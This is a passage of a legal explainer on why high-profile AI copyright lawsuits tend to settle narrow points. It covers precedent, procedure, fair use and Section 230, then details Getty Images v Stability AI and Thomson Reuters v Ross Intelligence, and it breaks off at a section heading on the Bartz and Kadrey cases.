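# Why high-profile AI test cases often settle narrow issues instead of central ones

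## How a lawsuit makes a rule, and where its main question can drop out

A test case is a lawsuit that the public, an industry or the parties expect to decide a legal question for many people beyond those involved. Within a few years, authors, newspapers, record companies and bereaved parents have brought many such cases against AI developers, and commentators have called one after another the landmark that would settle the law. Most of these supposed landmarks that have ended did not answer the question that made them famous.

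AI copyright lawsuits far outnumber decisions on AI training. *Map of AI copyright lawsuits* (2026), from the tracking website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, found 107 suits worldwide in mid-February 2026 and only seven decisions on AI training. By the end of August, the same site's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) counted 139 suits in the United States alone. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reported on 5 November that US courts had still not settled whether AI firms may train on copyrighted work.

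That last issue is a central question, the general legal issue that makes a test case famous. A narrow ruling rests on a side issue, a particular set of facts or a thin record (the evidence before the court), so it settles little for anyone but the parties. In *AI Copyright Litigation Update*, the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) listed three US rulings on whether AI training was lawful copying. By July 2026 the parties had settled one of the cases, a judge had decided another on an undeveloped record, and the third was on appeal. The copyright owner won that appeal in September. In the opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". In Britain, Getty Images' suit against the image-generator company Stability AI was also billed as a test case. According to Best Law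 Firms' *AI's War in the Courtroom*, it stalled when Getty could not secure evidence about how Stability had trained its model.

### How a decision becomes a rule

The United States, like England, is a common law country, so judges give weight to earlier decisions on the same question. How much weight depends on which part of the earlier decision is at issue and which court made it.

The holding is the part of a decision that the court needed to reach its result. A dictum is a remark that the result did not depend on. Suppose a photographer sues an AI company, and the judge dismisses the suit because the photographer never registered the pictures with the Copyright Office, but adds that training on them would have been lawful anyway. The point about registration is the holding. The remark about training is a dictum, and no later court has to follow it, however much publicity it gets. The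 usual reason, which the lawyer Marty Lederman gave on a law discussion list, is that a dictum was not necessary to resolve the actual dispute between the parties. Later judges also have some say in what counts as the holding, since a judge who dislikes an earlier ruling can read it narrowly.

Whether a ruling binds a later court depends on which court issued it. A court must follow binding precedent, and it may follow persuasive precedent if the reasoning convinces it. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, 2025), a guide for Georgetown law students, describes three levels of federal courts. Lawsuits begin and trials take place in the 94 district courts at the bottom. The next level has 12 regional courts of appeals, each covering its own group of districts, and the Federal Circuit, which takes patent appeals. The Supreme Court is at the top. A court must follow only the higher courts that cover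 its own territory. A Third Circuit ruling therefore binds federal trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but a judge in California need not follow it.

A court of appeals usually decides cases in panels of three judges, and later panels of the same court treat those decisions as binding. For an unusually important question, the whole court can sit together ("en banc"), and its ruling overrides any panel's.

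District courts have no courts below them, so their decisions bind no other court. In *David Shelby v. M. Gelios, et al* (2010), the Seventh Circuit said that a district judge's ruling has no authority even within its own district, because the other judges there are free to disagree. In a footnote to *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), reproduced by the legal research service Alexi, the Supreme Court said that the ruling does not bind even the same judge in a different case. The judgment does bind the parties to the case.

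This matters for AI because nearly all the famous rulings so far come from district judges. In June 2025, two judges in the Northern District of California ruled on AI training two days apart, with opposing reasoning. Neither decision is binding precedent, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) pointed out, so the disagreement can stand until a higher court resolves it.

State courts are separate from the federal system, and the decisions of federal district and appeals courts do not bind them. Suits over injury, including many about harm from chatbots, usually rest on state law. A federal judge who hears such a suit has to work out what the state's law is, but the state's courts can interpret it differently.

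### Courts answer the questions that parties bring

Under the principle of party presentation, the parties in a US lawsuit frame the issues and the judge rules on those, so a judge who wants to settle a central question cannot simply take it up. In *United States v. Sineneng-Smith*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held part of an immigration law unconstitutional after adopting an argument made by outside groups in place of the case the defendant had presented. The U.S. Supreme Court called this a "drastic departure" from the principle and an abuse of discretion. More recently, according to the Missouri public defender Greg Mermelstein, the Supreme Court reversed another appeals court for ordering relief on a claim that the prisoner had not made.

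Outside groups may still give their views as *amici curiae*, or friends of the court. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 Judge Sidney Stein approved the filing of 56 such briefs in the combined copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. They came from news publishers, library associations, law professors and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, among others. The number is a fair measure of how many people expect a rule from the case, but filing a brief gives no control over that rule. The parties chose the claims and asked the judge in September to rule without a trial. If they settle first, he will not rule on the issues the briefs raise, and if he does rule, the decision will be a district court's.

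### Fair use and Section 230

Two US statutes come up in most of these disputes.

Fair use is a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. The judge weighs four factors case by case. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts ask here whether the copying was "transformative", meaning that it served a new purpose rather than standing in for the original. The second is the nature of the work; a novel has stronger protection than a compilation of facts. The third is how much of the work the defendant copied, and the fourth is the effect on the work's potential market or value. CALI's *Fair Use*, a textbook chapter, observes that courts rely heavily on these four. According to the notes printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 107* (2008), Congress chose not to write a more exact rule because of the "endless variety of situations"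 that can arise. So even a judge who reaches the central question in a training case rules on one developer's copying and its effect on one market, and the next developer can argue that its own facts differ.

Section 230 is a 1996 statute that shields online services from liability for what other people post. Under its main sentence, no service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided (*47 USCS § 230*). Brannon and Holmes explain in *Section 230*, an overview for Congress, that the shield does not extend to a company's own material. The two are hard to tell apart because the statute's definition of a provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A chatbot's reply draws on text that other people wrote, but the developer's system produces the words, and the 1996 definition does not mention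 that situation. Where the shield applies, the suit normally ends without the court deciding whether the service did anything wrong.

### From complaint to final appeal

A civil lawsuit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts and the claims. Each claim is a separate legal ground for suing. The plaintiff must have standing, meaning a real injury, suffered or about to happen, that the court can remedy. Without standing, the case ends before the court considers whether the defendant broke the law. The plaintiff can also drop a claim at almost any point, even during the trial, and the judge then doesn't rule on it.

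A defendant usually starts by filing a motion to dismiss, an early request to end the case, which the judge decides by assuming that the alleged facts are true. If the complaint leaves out something the law requires, the judge can dismiss it without deciding the case's main question. A judge who denies the motion has found only that the plaintiff would have a case if the allegations were true. Much of the AI law reported in the press comes from rulings on these motions. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master List of Lawsuits v. AI* (2024, since updated) lists 26 rulings in AI copyright cases between September 2023 and November 2025. About half dealt with motions to dismiss, and only three decided whether copying to train an AI system was fair use.

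If the case goes on, the two sides exchange documents and question each other's witnesses in a phase called discovery, which can last for years in a big case. During discovery, a plaintiff may find that the proof of a central claim does not exist, is abroad, or costs more to obtain than the claim is worth.

Some plaintiffs also ask to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, in a class action, which requires the court's permission, called class certification. Fair Debt Lawyer, a law blog, summarises the four basic requirements as they came up in a debt-collection case: the class must be numerous (40 members was plenty), its members must share common questions, the named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the rest, and those plaintiffs must represent the others adequately. In a suit for damages, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones. If the judge refuses certification,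 a suit on behalf of thousands shrinks to the claims of a few named people, who may not find it worth continuing. Certification exposes the defendant to everyone's claims at once, which sharply increases the pressure to settle.

The next stage is summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge gives when the facts that matter are not in real dispute. The main question can drop out here in three ways. One side may have weak evidence, and the judge then decides only that this party, with this record, did not prove its point. One side may concede a point, sometimes just for the purposes of the motion, and the judge will then assume it without examining it. Or another ground may be enough to decide the case. Ritti and Whitford (2026) noted on the day of the hearing, in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, that the Thomson Reuters appeal could have gone this third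 way. If the judges had found the copied legal summaries too uncreative for copyright protection, there would have been nothing to infringe and no reason to discuss fair use.

Cases that remain go to trial. Juries usually give verdicts without reasons, so even if a plaintiff wins on the most closely watched issue, later judges will have little reasoning to work with.

The loser can then appeal. The winner generally cannot, even if it won on a technicality and wanted a ruling on the main issue. In *Camreta v. Greene*, the U.S. Supreme Court recognised an exception for government officials who had won on immunity but wanted review of a constitutional ruling against them. Private companies have no such general right. Appeals courts also normally refuse to consider a point that a party forfeited by failing to raise it in time. Judges can be strict about the limits of an appeal. In *Greenlaw v.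 United States*, an appeals court noticed that a prisoner's sentence was 15 years too short and ordered the increase. The Supreme Court held that it could not, because the government had not appealed.

Appeals ordinarily wait until the trial court has finished. The main way to appeal sooner is an interlocutory appeal, which covers selected questions while the case is still going and generally needs the consent of both the trial judge and the appeals court. It can still be slow. In a suit by programmers over GitHub's AI coding assistant, the trial judge agreed to one in September 2024 and the Ninth Circuit in December, but the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World still listed the case as on appeal at the end of August 2026. After the court of appeals rules, a party can ask the Supreme Court for review. The justices accept only a small fraction of these requests, and a refusal sets no precedent.

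The parties may settle at any stage. Outside class actions they seldom need the judge's approval, and a settlement creates no precedent. Any earlier ruling in the case normally stands, but the chance to test it on appeal is lost. Bloomberg Government's commentary *An Anthropic Deal Won't Jeopardize the Affordable AI Future* complained of this loss in the AI company Anthropic's settlement with book authors. A settlement can also be partial. In two suits by record companies against AI music generators, some plaintiffs have settled and others are carrying on, so fewer are still pursuing the question.

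Insolvency is the last way the main question can drop out. Bankruptcy usually halts lawsuits against a company automatically, and a plaintiff has little reason to spend years pursuing a defendant that cannot pay. Some cases still reach a ruling, though. Ross Intelligence was already "defunct", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, when the Third Circuit ruled against it in the Thomson Reuters appeal.

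Courts do decide some central questions. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture, naming his machine as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, Thaler sued, and the courts held that a work made solely by a machine cannot have copyright. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The two sides had no real dispute over the facts, and the defendant was a public office with little reason to pay for a settlement.

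## Getty Images v Stability AI: the training claim was withdrawn during the trial

Getty Images' suit against Stability AI went to a full trial, but Getty withdrew its central claim, about training, a few days before the end. Getty licenses photographs and video to newspapers, advertisers and other businesses in more than 200 countries. In January 2023 it sued Stability, an English company whose image generator, Stable Diffusion, makes pictures from written prompts. Getty alleged that Stability had taken millions of photographs from Getty's websites without permission to train the system. The UK has no equivalent of the American fair use defence, and according to the law firm Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*, creators and AI companies had been waiting to see how the High Court would apply English copyright law to the industry. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith's judgment, *Getty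 Images v Stability AI* (2025), runs to about 200 pages but does not decide whether training on copyrighted pictures is lawful.

### The claims that Getty dropped

Researchers at a Munich university developed the first versions of Stable Diffusion, using computing power that Stability rented from Amazon. The training data came from LAION-5B, a German non-profit's list of 5.85 billion web links to captioned images. The list contains only links, so the developers had to download the images before training on them. Stability admitted that it had used at least some of Getty's images. It also accepted, for the purposes of the suit, that one part of the list linked to about 12.3 million items from Getty's collection.

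The parties disagreed about where the copying had happened. UK copyright law covers copying in the UK, and Stability said all the training had taken place on servers elsewhere. In July 2023, before filing a defence, it asked the court to end the training claim early. Smith refused, and after repeated hearings the case went to trial on liability in June 2025.

Getty gave up most of its case after cross-examining Stability's witnesses, shortly before closing submissions. It withdrew the training claim because it had no evidence that anyone had trained or developed the model in the UK. It also dropped its claim that particular pictures generated by Stable Diffusion copied its photographs. Stability had since blocked the prompts that produced those pictures, so Getty already had most of what a court order would have given it. Finally, Getty withdrew its claim for infringement of database right,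 which protects people who invest in building a collection of data, because that claim depended on the other two.

The court made no finding on whether the training took place abroad, because Stability had not asked for a formal declaration on the point. Smith wrote that considering abandoned issues was not part of the court's task, a principle much like party presentation in the United States.

### Whether a model can be an infringing copy

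The one remaining copyright claim, for secondary infringement, did not depend on training in Britain. Secondary infringement is importing or dealing in unlawful copies, rather than making them. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a business commits it by importing or distributing an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. If a dealer ships pirated paperbacks to London from a printer overseas, for example, the court asks whether printing them in Britain would have been unlawful.

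Getty applied the same reasoning to a computer file. It argued that the article was Stable Diffusion's set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. People in the UK had downloaded the weights. Getty said that making them had required the developers to copy its photographs and repeatedly expose the model to them, which would have infringed its copyright if done in the UK.

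Stability replied first that an article has to be a physical object. Smith disagreed. The Act does not define "article", but it defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means". In 1988 that meant things like floppy disks and magnetic tape, but English courts generally read statutes as "always speaking", so the words can cover later inventions of the same kind. Smith concluded that an electronic copy in cloud storage could be an infringing copy and therefore an article. She reasoned that copyright owners would otherwise lose protection whenever a copy was electronic and people dealt in it electronically.

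Getty lost, however, on whether the weights of Stable Diffusion were an infringing copy. Both sides relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case in which a memory chip had held copied Sony data for a fraction of a second. The judge held that the chip was an infringing copy, but only while it held the data. Getty pointed to his remark that keeping the copy was no part of the definition, and argued that only the way the article was made counted. Smith accepted that an article need not go on holding a copy, but ruled that it must have held one at some point, and the weights never had. According to an expert witness, the training images took up about 220 terabytes and the weights of the early versions 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less. Smith described the weights as the product of patterns learnt from the images, so they were not an infringing copy even if the developers had made millions of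 copies during training.

The copyright holding depends on what Getty chose to argue. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones in its training data, a failure that engineers call memorisation. The most likely cause is that the same picture appears many times in the data. Getty never alleged that the weights contained any of its photographs, and it offered no evidence that the model had memorised one. The blog post *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* attributes the "no copy" finding partly to the evidence and partly to Getty's concessions, and reports that critics of AI companies have fiercely attacked the finding. A claimant who could show memorisation would be bringing a case that Smith did not decide. A Munich court heard such a case the same month, in which the music rights society GEMA had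 sued OpenAI over song lyrics, and found that the company's models did contain copies of them.

Smith dismissed the claim because the model was not an infringing copy, so she did not need to decide whether an intangible thing could be an article. A later judge could therefore treat her finding on that point as a dictum. The same is true of the findings she added in case a higher court disagreed with her, including that downloads to British computers, of which there may have been millions, counted as imports, and that Stability knew enough about its training data to be liable if the model was an infringing copy. She also held, as Getty had accepted, that a person who uses Stable Diffusion through a website imports nothing if the model runs on servers abroad, because no copy of it reaches the UK.

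### The watermarks

Getty did win part of its trade mark claim. It puts a watermark with its own name, or that of its iStock business, on pictures that nobody has paid for, and Stable Diffusion had trained on enough of them that some of the images it generated carried imitations of the mark. Smith found that Stability had infringed Getty's trade marks when version 1 of the model produced iStock watermarks for people using it through Stability's own online services, and when version 2 produced Getty Images watermarks.

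The findings rest on three example pictures. Smith dismissed the claim for the later versions because there was no evidence that anyone in the UK had generated a watermark with them. She also rejected the argument that the watermarks had harmed the reputation of Getty's brands or allowed Stability to exploit it, since people were likely to discard a watermarked picture. She could not tell how many such pictures users had made, and she refused extra damages. She described her findings as "historic and extremely limited in scope".

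Both companies announced that they had won, but Iain Connor, an intellectual property lawyer at the firm Michelmores, told Press Gazette that the case had been "a massive damp squib". According to Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025), Getty stressed that the model's provider, not the user, was responsible for the marks. That is probably the part of the trade mark ruling most useful for later cases, because other developers will also want to argue that users are responsible. Stability said that the judgment resolved the copyright concerns at the core of the case, which is hard to reconcile with the withdrawal of the training claim.

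### The appeal

The two sides returned to court in December 2025 to settle the terms of the final order, including how to record the end of the abandoned claims. In a short ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith (2025) dismissed the claims, a more final outcome for Getty than discontinuing them, because Getty had pursued them to closing submissions "at vast expense". She also had the order state that Getty had pursued the claims that far and then abandoned them, so that no one, in the UK or elsewhere, could later suggest that the court had decided them. Stability therefore cannot cite the dismissal as a ruling that its training was lawful.

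In the same ruling, she gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement. No court had yet considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model, and she thought reasonable lawyers could differ about it. She refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings.

The Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026. The BPI, the trade body for British record companies, intervened. Its members have an interest in whether the same reasoning would apply to models trained on music. No judgment had been reported by early December.

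Lawyers have disagreed about how much the appeal covers. The firm Mills & Reeve expected the court to consider both whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy and whether Smith was right that Stable Diffusion does not contain copies of Getty's works. Popple and Acton (2026), of the firm Taylor Wessing, wrote that the court would not address the second question. Their reading fits the record better, because Getty did not argue at trial that the model stored its pictures, and Smith gave permission for the appeal on the basis that it raised a pure question of law.

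If Stability wins, a model that never held a copy will fall outside the import rule wherever its developer trained it, and the ruling will bind the High Court. A win for Getty could bring the abandoned question back. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of Gen AI* points out that the court would have to ask whether making Stable Diffusion in the UK would have infringed copyright. Its answer could indicate how it would view training that took place in Britain. Getty would first have to overcome Smith's holding that "making" an intangible article means producing the finished file and does not include the learning process leading up to it. On her reading, the copying during training would not be part of the making.

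The court has no claim before it about training in Britain or about the pictures Stable Diffusion generates. It is also unlikely to set a binding precedent on models that have memorised works.

Getty also sued Stability in the United States, first in Delaware in February 2023 and then, after dropping that case, in San Francisco in August 2025. Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry* reports that Getty intends to rely there on the English findings of fact, for example that Stability used its works in training in the United States. But Smith made no finding on where the training took place and declined to say how many of Getty's works Stability had used. Even in the small sample she examined, Getty could not prove that it owned two photographs of storm clouds over an Australian cricket ground, because its employment records for the photographer were inconsistent. For the California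 case, the judgment gives Getty mostly Stability's admissions and internal messages in which staff discussed removing watermarks and expected a legal fight. Contreras's July 2026 list of US rulings on training included none from this suit.

### Whether the ruling invites developers to train abroad

The most common criticism of the outcome is that it shows developers how to avoid UK copyright law. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can train their models outside the UK and that UK law will not apply to them. Mills & Reeve thought the outcome might discourage companies from training models in Britain, which would run against the government's ambition to make the country a centre of AI development.

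The usual reply is that copyright is territorial by design. Each country's law governs copying within its borders, so British law does not cover copying on a server in Virginia. On this view there is no loophole, and Getty brought its training claim in the wrong country. Smith wrote that Getty might be able to pursue such a case where the training had happened.

This answer seems right about the training claim but is less convincing about imports, because the Act already departs from strict territoriality there. Parliament wrote the rule on imported articles to stop people copying abroad and then bringing the results into the country, and Getty's counsel argued that models trained overseas were an example of this. Smith answered that the rule is aimed at copies and that a model which is not a copy falls outside its purpose. Her answer depends on her reading of "infringing copy", which is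 under appeal.

The case has probably had little effect so far on where developers train their models. Stable Diffusion's developers used servers outside the UK in 2022, before any court had ruled, and Slaughter and May observes that most generative models already come from abroad. But a company that trains in Britain risks a claim that no court has decided, while under the judgment one that trains elsewhere and offers the model for download in Britain is safe from UK copyright law for now, as long as the weights contain no copies.

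A win for Getty would remove only part of that difference, because it would apply to models that people download. A developer could avoid it by keeping the weights on foreign servers and selling access over the internet, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic already sell their most capable models. The burden would then fall mainly on companies that publish their weights.

Territoriality also makes infringement harder to prove, because a developer knows where its servers are but a copyright owner may have to sue to find out. Getty conceded the point only at the end of the trial. It told BusinessCloud that it had spent millions of pounds to get that far against one company, and it called on governments, including the UK's, to make developers disclose more about their training.

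## Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence: the first appeal ruling on AI training rested on unusual facts

Unlike Getty, Thomson Reuters never dropped its training claim. It sued the start-up Ross Intelligence in 2020, and in September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled that Ross's training was not fair use. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) called the decision the first of its kind by a US appeals court. The court decided the central question, but for a search engine that wrote no text and that Ross had built to compete with Thomson Reuters, whose material it copied.

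### What Ross built and what it copied

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a subscription database where lawyers look up court decisions. Anyone may copy the decisions, because US copyright does not cover the text of judicial opinions. It can cover what Westlaw's editors add, and the headnotes matter most in this case. A headnote is a short statement of one point of law from a decision. It appears above the decision and links to the passage it came from. The editors generally keep close to the court's wording, but each headnote has to make sense to someone who has not read the case. Westlaw also sorts decisions by legal topic, using an index called the Key Number System.

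Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. Lawyers typed questions in ordinary language, and Ross's system returned relevant passages from about ten million court decisions.

To train the system, Ross needed legal questions paired with good and bad answers. It asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from LegalEase Solutions. Each memo contained one legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, which the drafters had labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The system learned from these examples which kinds of passages answer which kinds of questions.

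LegalEase's drafters based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. Their instructions told them not to paste in headnotes, but thousands of the questions came very close to the headnotes' wording. The real examples are under seal, so the trial judge made one up, in which the headnote sets out the legal test for originality and the memo question asks, in almost the same words, whether that is the test. The passage drafters labelled "great" was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so the memos drew on the editors' choice of passage as well as their wording.

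### The trial judge changed his mind

The case went to Judge Stephanos Bibas of the Third Circuit, who was filling in at the federal trial court in Delaware. In 2023 he left most of the dispute to a jury. While preparing for the trial, due in August 2024, he studied the material again, decided his ruling had not gone far enough, postponed the trial and invited new motions for summary judgment. In February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters on most of the issues he had left open.

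Bibas began with originality, since copyright protects only original work. In 2023 he had thought that a headnote's originality depended on how much its wording overlapped with the decision it summarised. He now compared the editor to a sculptor, who creates a protected work by choosing what to cut from a block of marble. On this view, even a headnote that quotes a court word for word is original, because an editor picked those words out of a long decision. The Supreme Court requires only a minimal degree of creativity, and he found that the headnotes and the Key Number System both met that standard.

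Thomson Reuters accused Ross of copying 21,787 headnotes. Bibas examined 2,830 for which Ross's own expert had found that the memo questions closely resembled the headnotes and differed a good deal from the court decisions. He compared them one by one and held that Ross had infringed 2,243, about a tenth of the number in dispute, provided their copyrights had not expired. He left the others for trial.

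The four fair use factors split evenly. Bibas gave Ross the second, the nature of the work, because headnotes are less creative than novels or art. He also gave it the third, the amount copied, because Ross's users saw only court decisions, not headnotes. Thomson Reuters won the other two, which courts weigh most heavily.

On the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use, Bibas relied on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's art. Under that decision, this factor is unlikely to favor a commercial use with the same or a highly similar purpose as the original. Westlaw is a legal research tool, and Ross had taken its headnotes to develop a rival one.

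Ross argued that it had copied only at an intermediate step. It had turned the headnotes into numerical data to train its system, and no customer ever received one. Courts had accepted intermediate copying before, for example when a games company copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Bibas replied that those cases concerned software and that the companies had needed to copy to reach ideas that copyright does not protect. Ross could have written its own questions or paid LegalEase to write them without Westlaw. This part of his opinion probably matters most for other AI companies, because training a language model also means copying text and turning it into numbers. They would have to show that their copying, unlike Ross's, was necessary.

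For the fourth factor, Bibas considered the market for legal research platforms, where Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and a potential market for data to train legal AI systems. He held that an effect on the potential market was enough, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used its headnotes to train AI. Ross had the burden of showing that this market did not exist or would not be harmed, and he found its evidence insufficient.

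He also noted that "only non-generative AI is before me today". According to a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), generative models create new text, images or other material, while non-generative ones analyse and classify data. Ross's system ranked passages that judges had already written.

The same judge's two rulings, on largely the same evidence, suggest how hard it was for a developer to predict the result. The 2023 opinion left open that a jury might accept Ross's defence, but the February 2025 ruling removed that possibility.

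### Ross presented the appeal as a case about AI

Ross needed an interlocutory appeal because the case had not finished, and Bibas agreed to one on 4 April 2025 (Moreno, *Westlaw Rival Gets Early Appeal Of 1st Fair Use AI Ruling*, 2025). He certified the questions of whether the headnotes and the Key Number System were original as a matter of law and whether Ross's use of the headnotes was fair. In its petition to the Third Circuit, Ross argued that neither of Bibas's opinions had answered the central question of the first fair use factor (IPWatchdog, *ROSS Intelligence Appeals Originality, Fair Use Rulings*, 2025). The appeals court took the case that June (Mealey's, *3rd Circuit Accepts Appeal In Legal Summary AI Copyright Suit*, 2025).

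By then many people outside the case expected it to make law for the whole industry. Law360's *Thompson Reuters Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* recorded nearly a dozen outside briefs supporting Ross, including some from law professors and technology groups. The law firm Stevens & Lee predicted in *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* that the effects would go far beyond legal research, and that a win for Thomson Reuters would push AI developers towards paying for licences.

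Ross encouraged this view. In March 2026 it wrote to the judges that finding fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, as Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reported. The letter cited court filings in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. At the June hearing, Ross's lawyer, Mr. Davies, said that Bibas's ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution", according to the Third Circuit's transcript (2026).

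The judges were more interested in the product. LawNext's *At 3rd Circuit, Judges Press ROSS and Thomson Reuters on Fair Use* (2026) reports that they repeatedly asked Davies how Ross differed from Westlaw for users. Judge Emil Bove also pressed him on whether a market for AI training could exist. Davies said there was none for headnotes as training material. He added that letting Thomson Reuters claim one would be circular, since any copyright owner could say it would have licensed the disputed use.

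The circularity objection is serious because, if the loss of a possible licence fee always counted as harm, the fourth factor would go against every unlicensed copier. Courts try to avoid this by counting only markets that copyright owners would generally develop or license, and the test Bibas applied includes that limit. But the limit gets weaker as AI companies buy more training data, because each licence is evidence that a market exists. Developers who pay for licences to avoid being sued may therefore make it harder for other developers to defend themselves in court.

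Davies also relied on an April 2026 decision by the same court. According to Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026), the judges found that an online research platform that had copied privately written building standards would probably succeed in its fair use defence. Ross argued that this decision required a ruling in its favour. The cases are similar in that both platforms copied private material about legal rules. A likely reason for the different results is that the building standards had become part of building codes, while the headnotes were one company's commentary on decisions that anyone could read for free. Bibas had made a similar point, writing that the public "has no right to Thomson Reuters's parsing of the law".

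### What the Third Circuit decided

The court ruled on 29 September 2026 but initially sealed its reasoning, so the earliest news reports gave only the result. Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the panel, upheld Bibas's rulings on the headnotes and fair use. The panel found that the undisputed evidence showed the headnotes had a "creative spark". It also found that Ross's use was not fair because Ross aspired to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used the material for a highly similar purpose.

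Ross's conduct made both findings easy to support. It ran advertisements comparing its platform directly with Westlaw and set its prices "in line with" Westlaw's. Its executives hoped customers would use the platform as a substitute, and some law firms did switch. Thomson Reuters had also trained an AI search function, WestSearch Plus, on the headnotes, so the two companies' purposes were close even at the training stage. Authors and photographers who sue AI companies can seldom show anything similar. Novelists, for example, do not usually sell language models, and general chatbot companies do not advertise themselves as replacements for particular books.

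Ross narrowed the ruling further by not contesting on appeal that it was responsible for what LegalEase and its subcontractor had done, or that they had copied headnotes. The court therefore had no reason to decide when a developer is liable for copying by its data suppliers. That question could matter a great deal in other cases, since many developers train on collections that someone else assembled, as Stability did.

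Ross also never challenged the originality of the Key Number System in its briefs, although the system was part of the first certified question. The panel treated the point as forfeited and did not address it, so Bibas's finding on the system stands only as a trial court's ruling. Whether Ross used the system is still a question for a jury.

### Whether the ruling reaches generative AI

The panel "went out of its way" to say that this was not a generative AI case, Law360 reported, but copyright lawyers expected parties in other AI suits to test its reasoning almost immediately. A ruling about one kind of system does not require judges to treat another kind the same way, even in the states where the Third Circuit's decisions are binding. Ross's search engine also differs considerably from the language models in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, the two suits over books that California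 judges ruled on in June 2025.

It is less clear how much the distinction should matter. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, called Bibas's version "murky". Bibas did not explain in the opinion what set Ross apart from generative systems. He also did not discuss seemingly comparable cases in which courts had allowed copying for plagiarism detection or the analysis of digitised library books, which also did not generate text.

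Ross won the third factor because its non-generative system never showed users a headnote. A company whose chatbot sometimes repeats passages from its training data could not make that argument. Generative developers have an advantage on the first and fourth factors, because a system that can write poems, letters and computer code has a less similar purpose to any one of the works it trained on and is less of a substitute for it. So the ruling seems to depend more on competition than on whether the system generates text. A company that trained a chatbot on Westlaw headnotes and sold it to lawyers as a replacement for Westlaw would have trouble distinguishing its case from Ross's. A non-generative tool that did not compete with its sources, such as a plagiarism detector, would have a much better chance.

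The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, takes a broader view in Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. After the 2025 ruling, the law firm Ballard Spahr had already thought that Bibas's treatment of current and potential markets, and his willingness to weigh all four factors without a jury, might carry over to generative AI. Another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, considered the same decision favourable to plaintiffs but "limited to its facts" in *Court Rules That Developer’s Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*. The appeal ruling can support both readings, because it gives plaintiffs who show direct competition an appeals court decision to cite but is much less help to those who cannot.

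### The criticism and the request for a rehearing

Some critics object to the decision's originality ruling, which would affect publishers and researchers who have nothing to do with AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), by Dave Hansen, argues that the court got the doctrine of merger wrong and did fair use a disservice. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are so few ways to express an idea that protecting the words would amount to protecting the idea. A one-sentence statement of a legal rule is a natural candidate for merger because an editor has few ways to summarize the rule accurately.

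Bibas had rejected the argument because there are many ways to express a point of law. This reasoning is fairly convincing for the 2,243 headnotes, because he picked ones whose wording clearly differed from the court's, so at least one other wording existed. It is weaker for headnotes that repeat a court's sentence. His sculptor comparison covers those too, but he did not find that Ross had infringed any of them.

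Ross asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case. The clerk had set a deadline of 3 November 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026). Ross argued in its petition, covered in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*, that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question". No decision on the petition had been reported by early December. If the full court takes the case, it would ordinarily set aside the panel's opinion, leaving no appeals ruling on AI training in force until the full court ruled.

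If the court refuses, Ross can still ask the Supreme Court for review. Otherwise the case goes back to Delaware, where a jury would have to decide which copyrights were still in force and whether Ross infringed the remaining headnotes. Ross shut its platform in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, five years before an appeals court ruled on whether its training had been lawful.

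## Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta: one case was settled, the other turned on thin evidence

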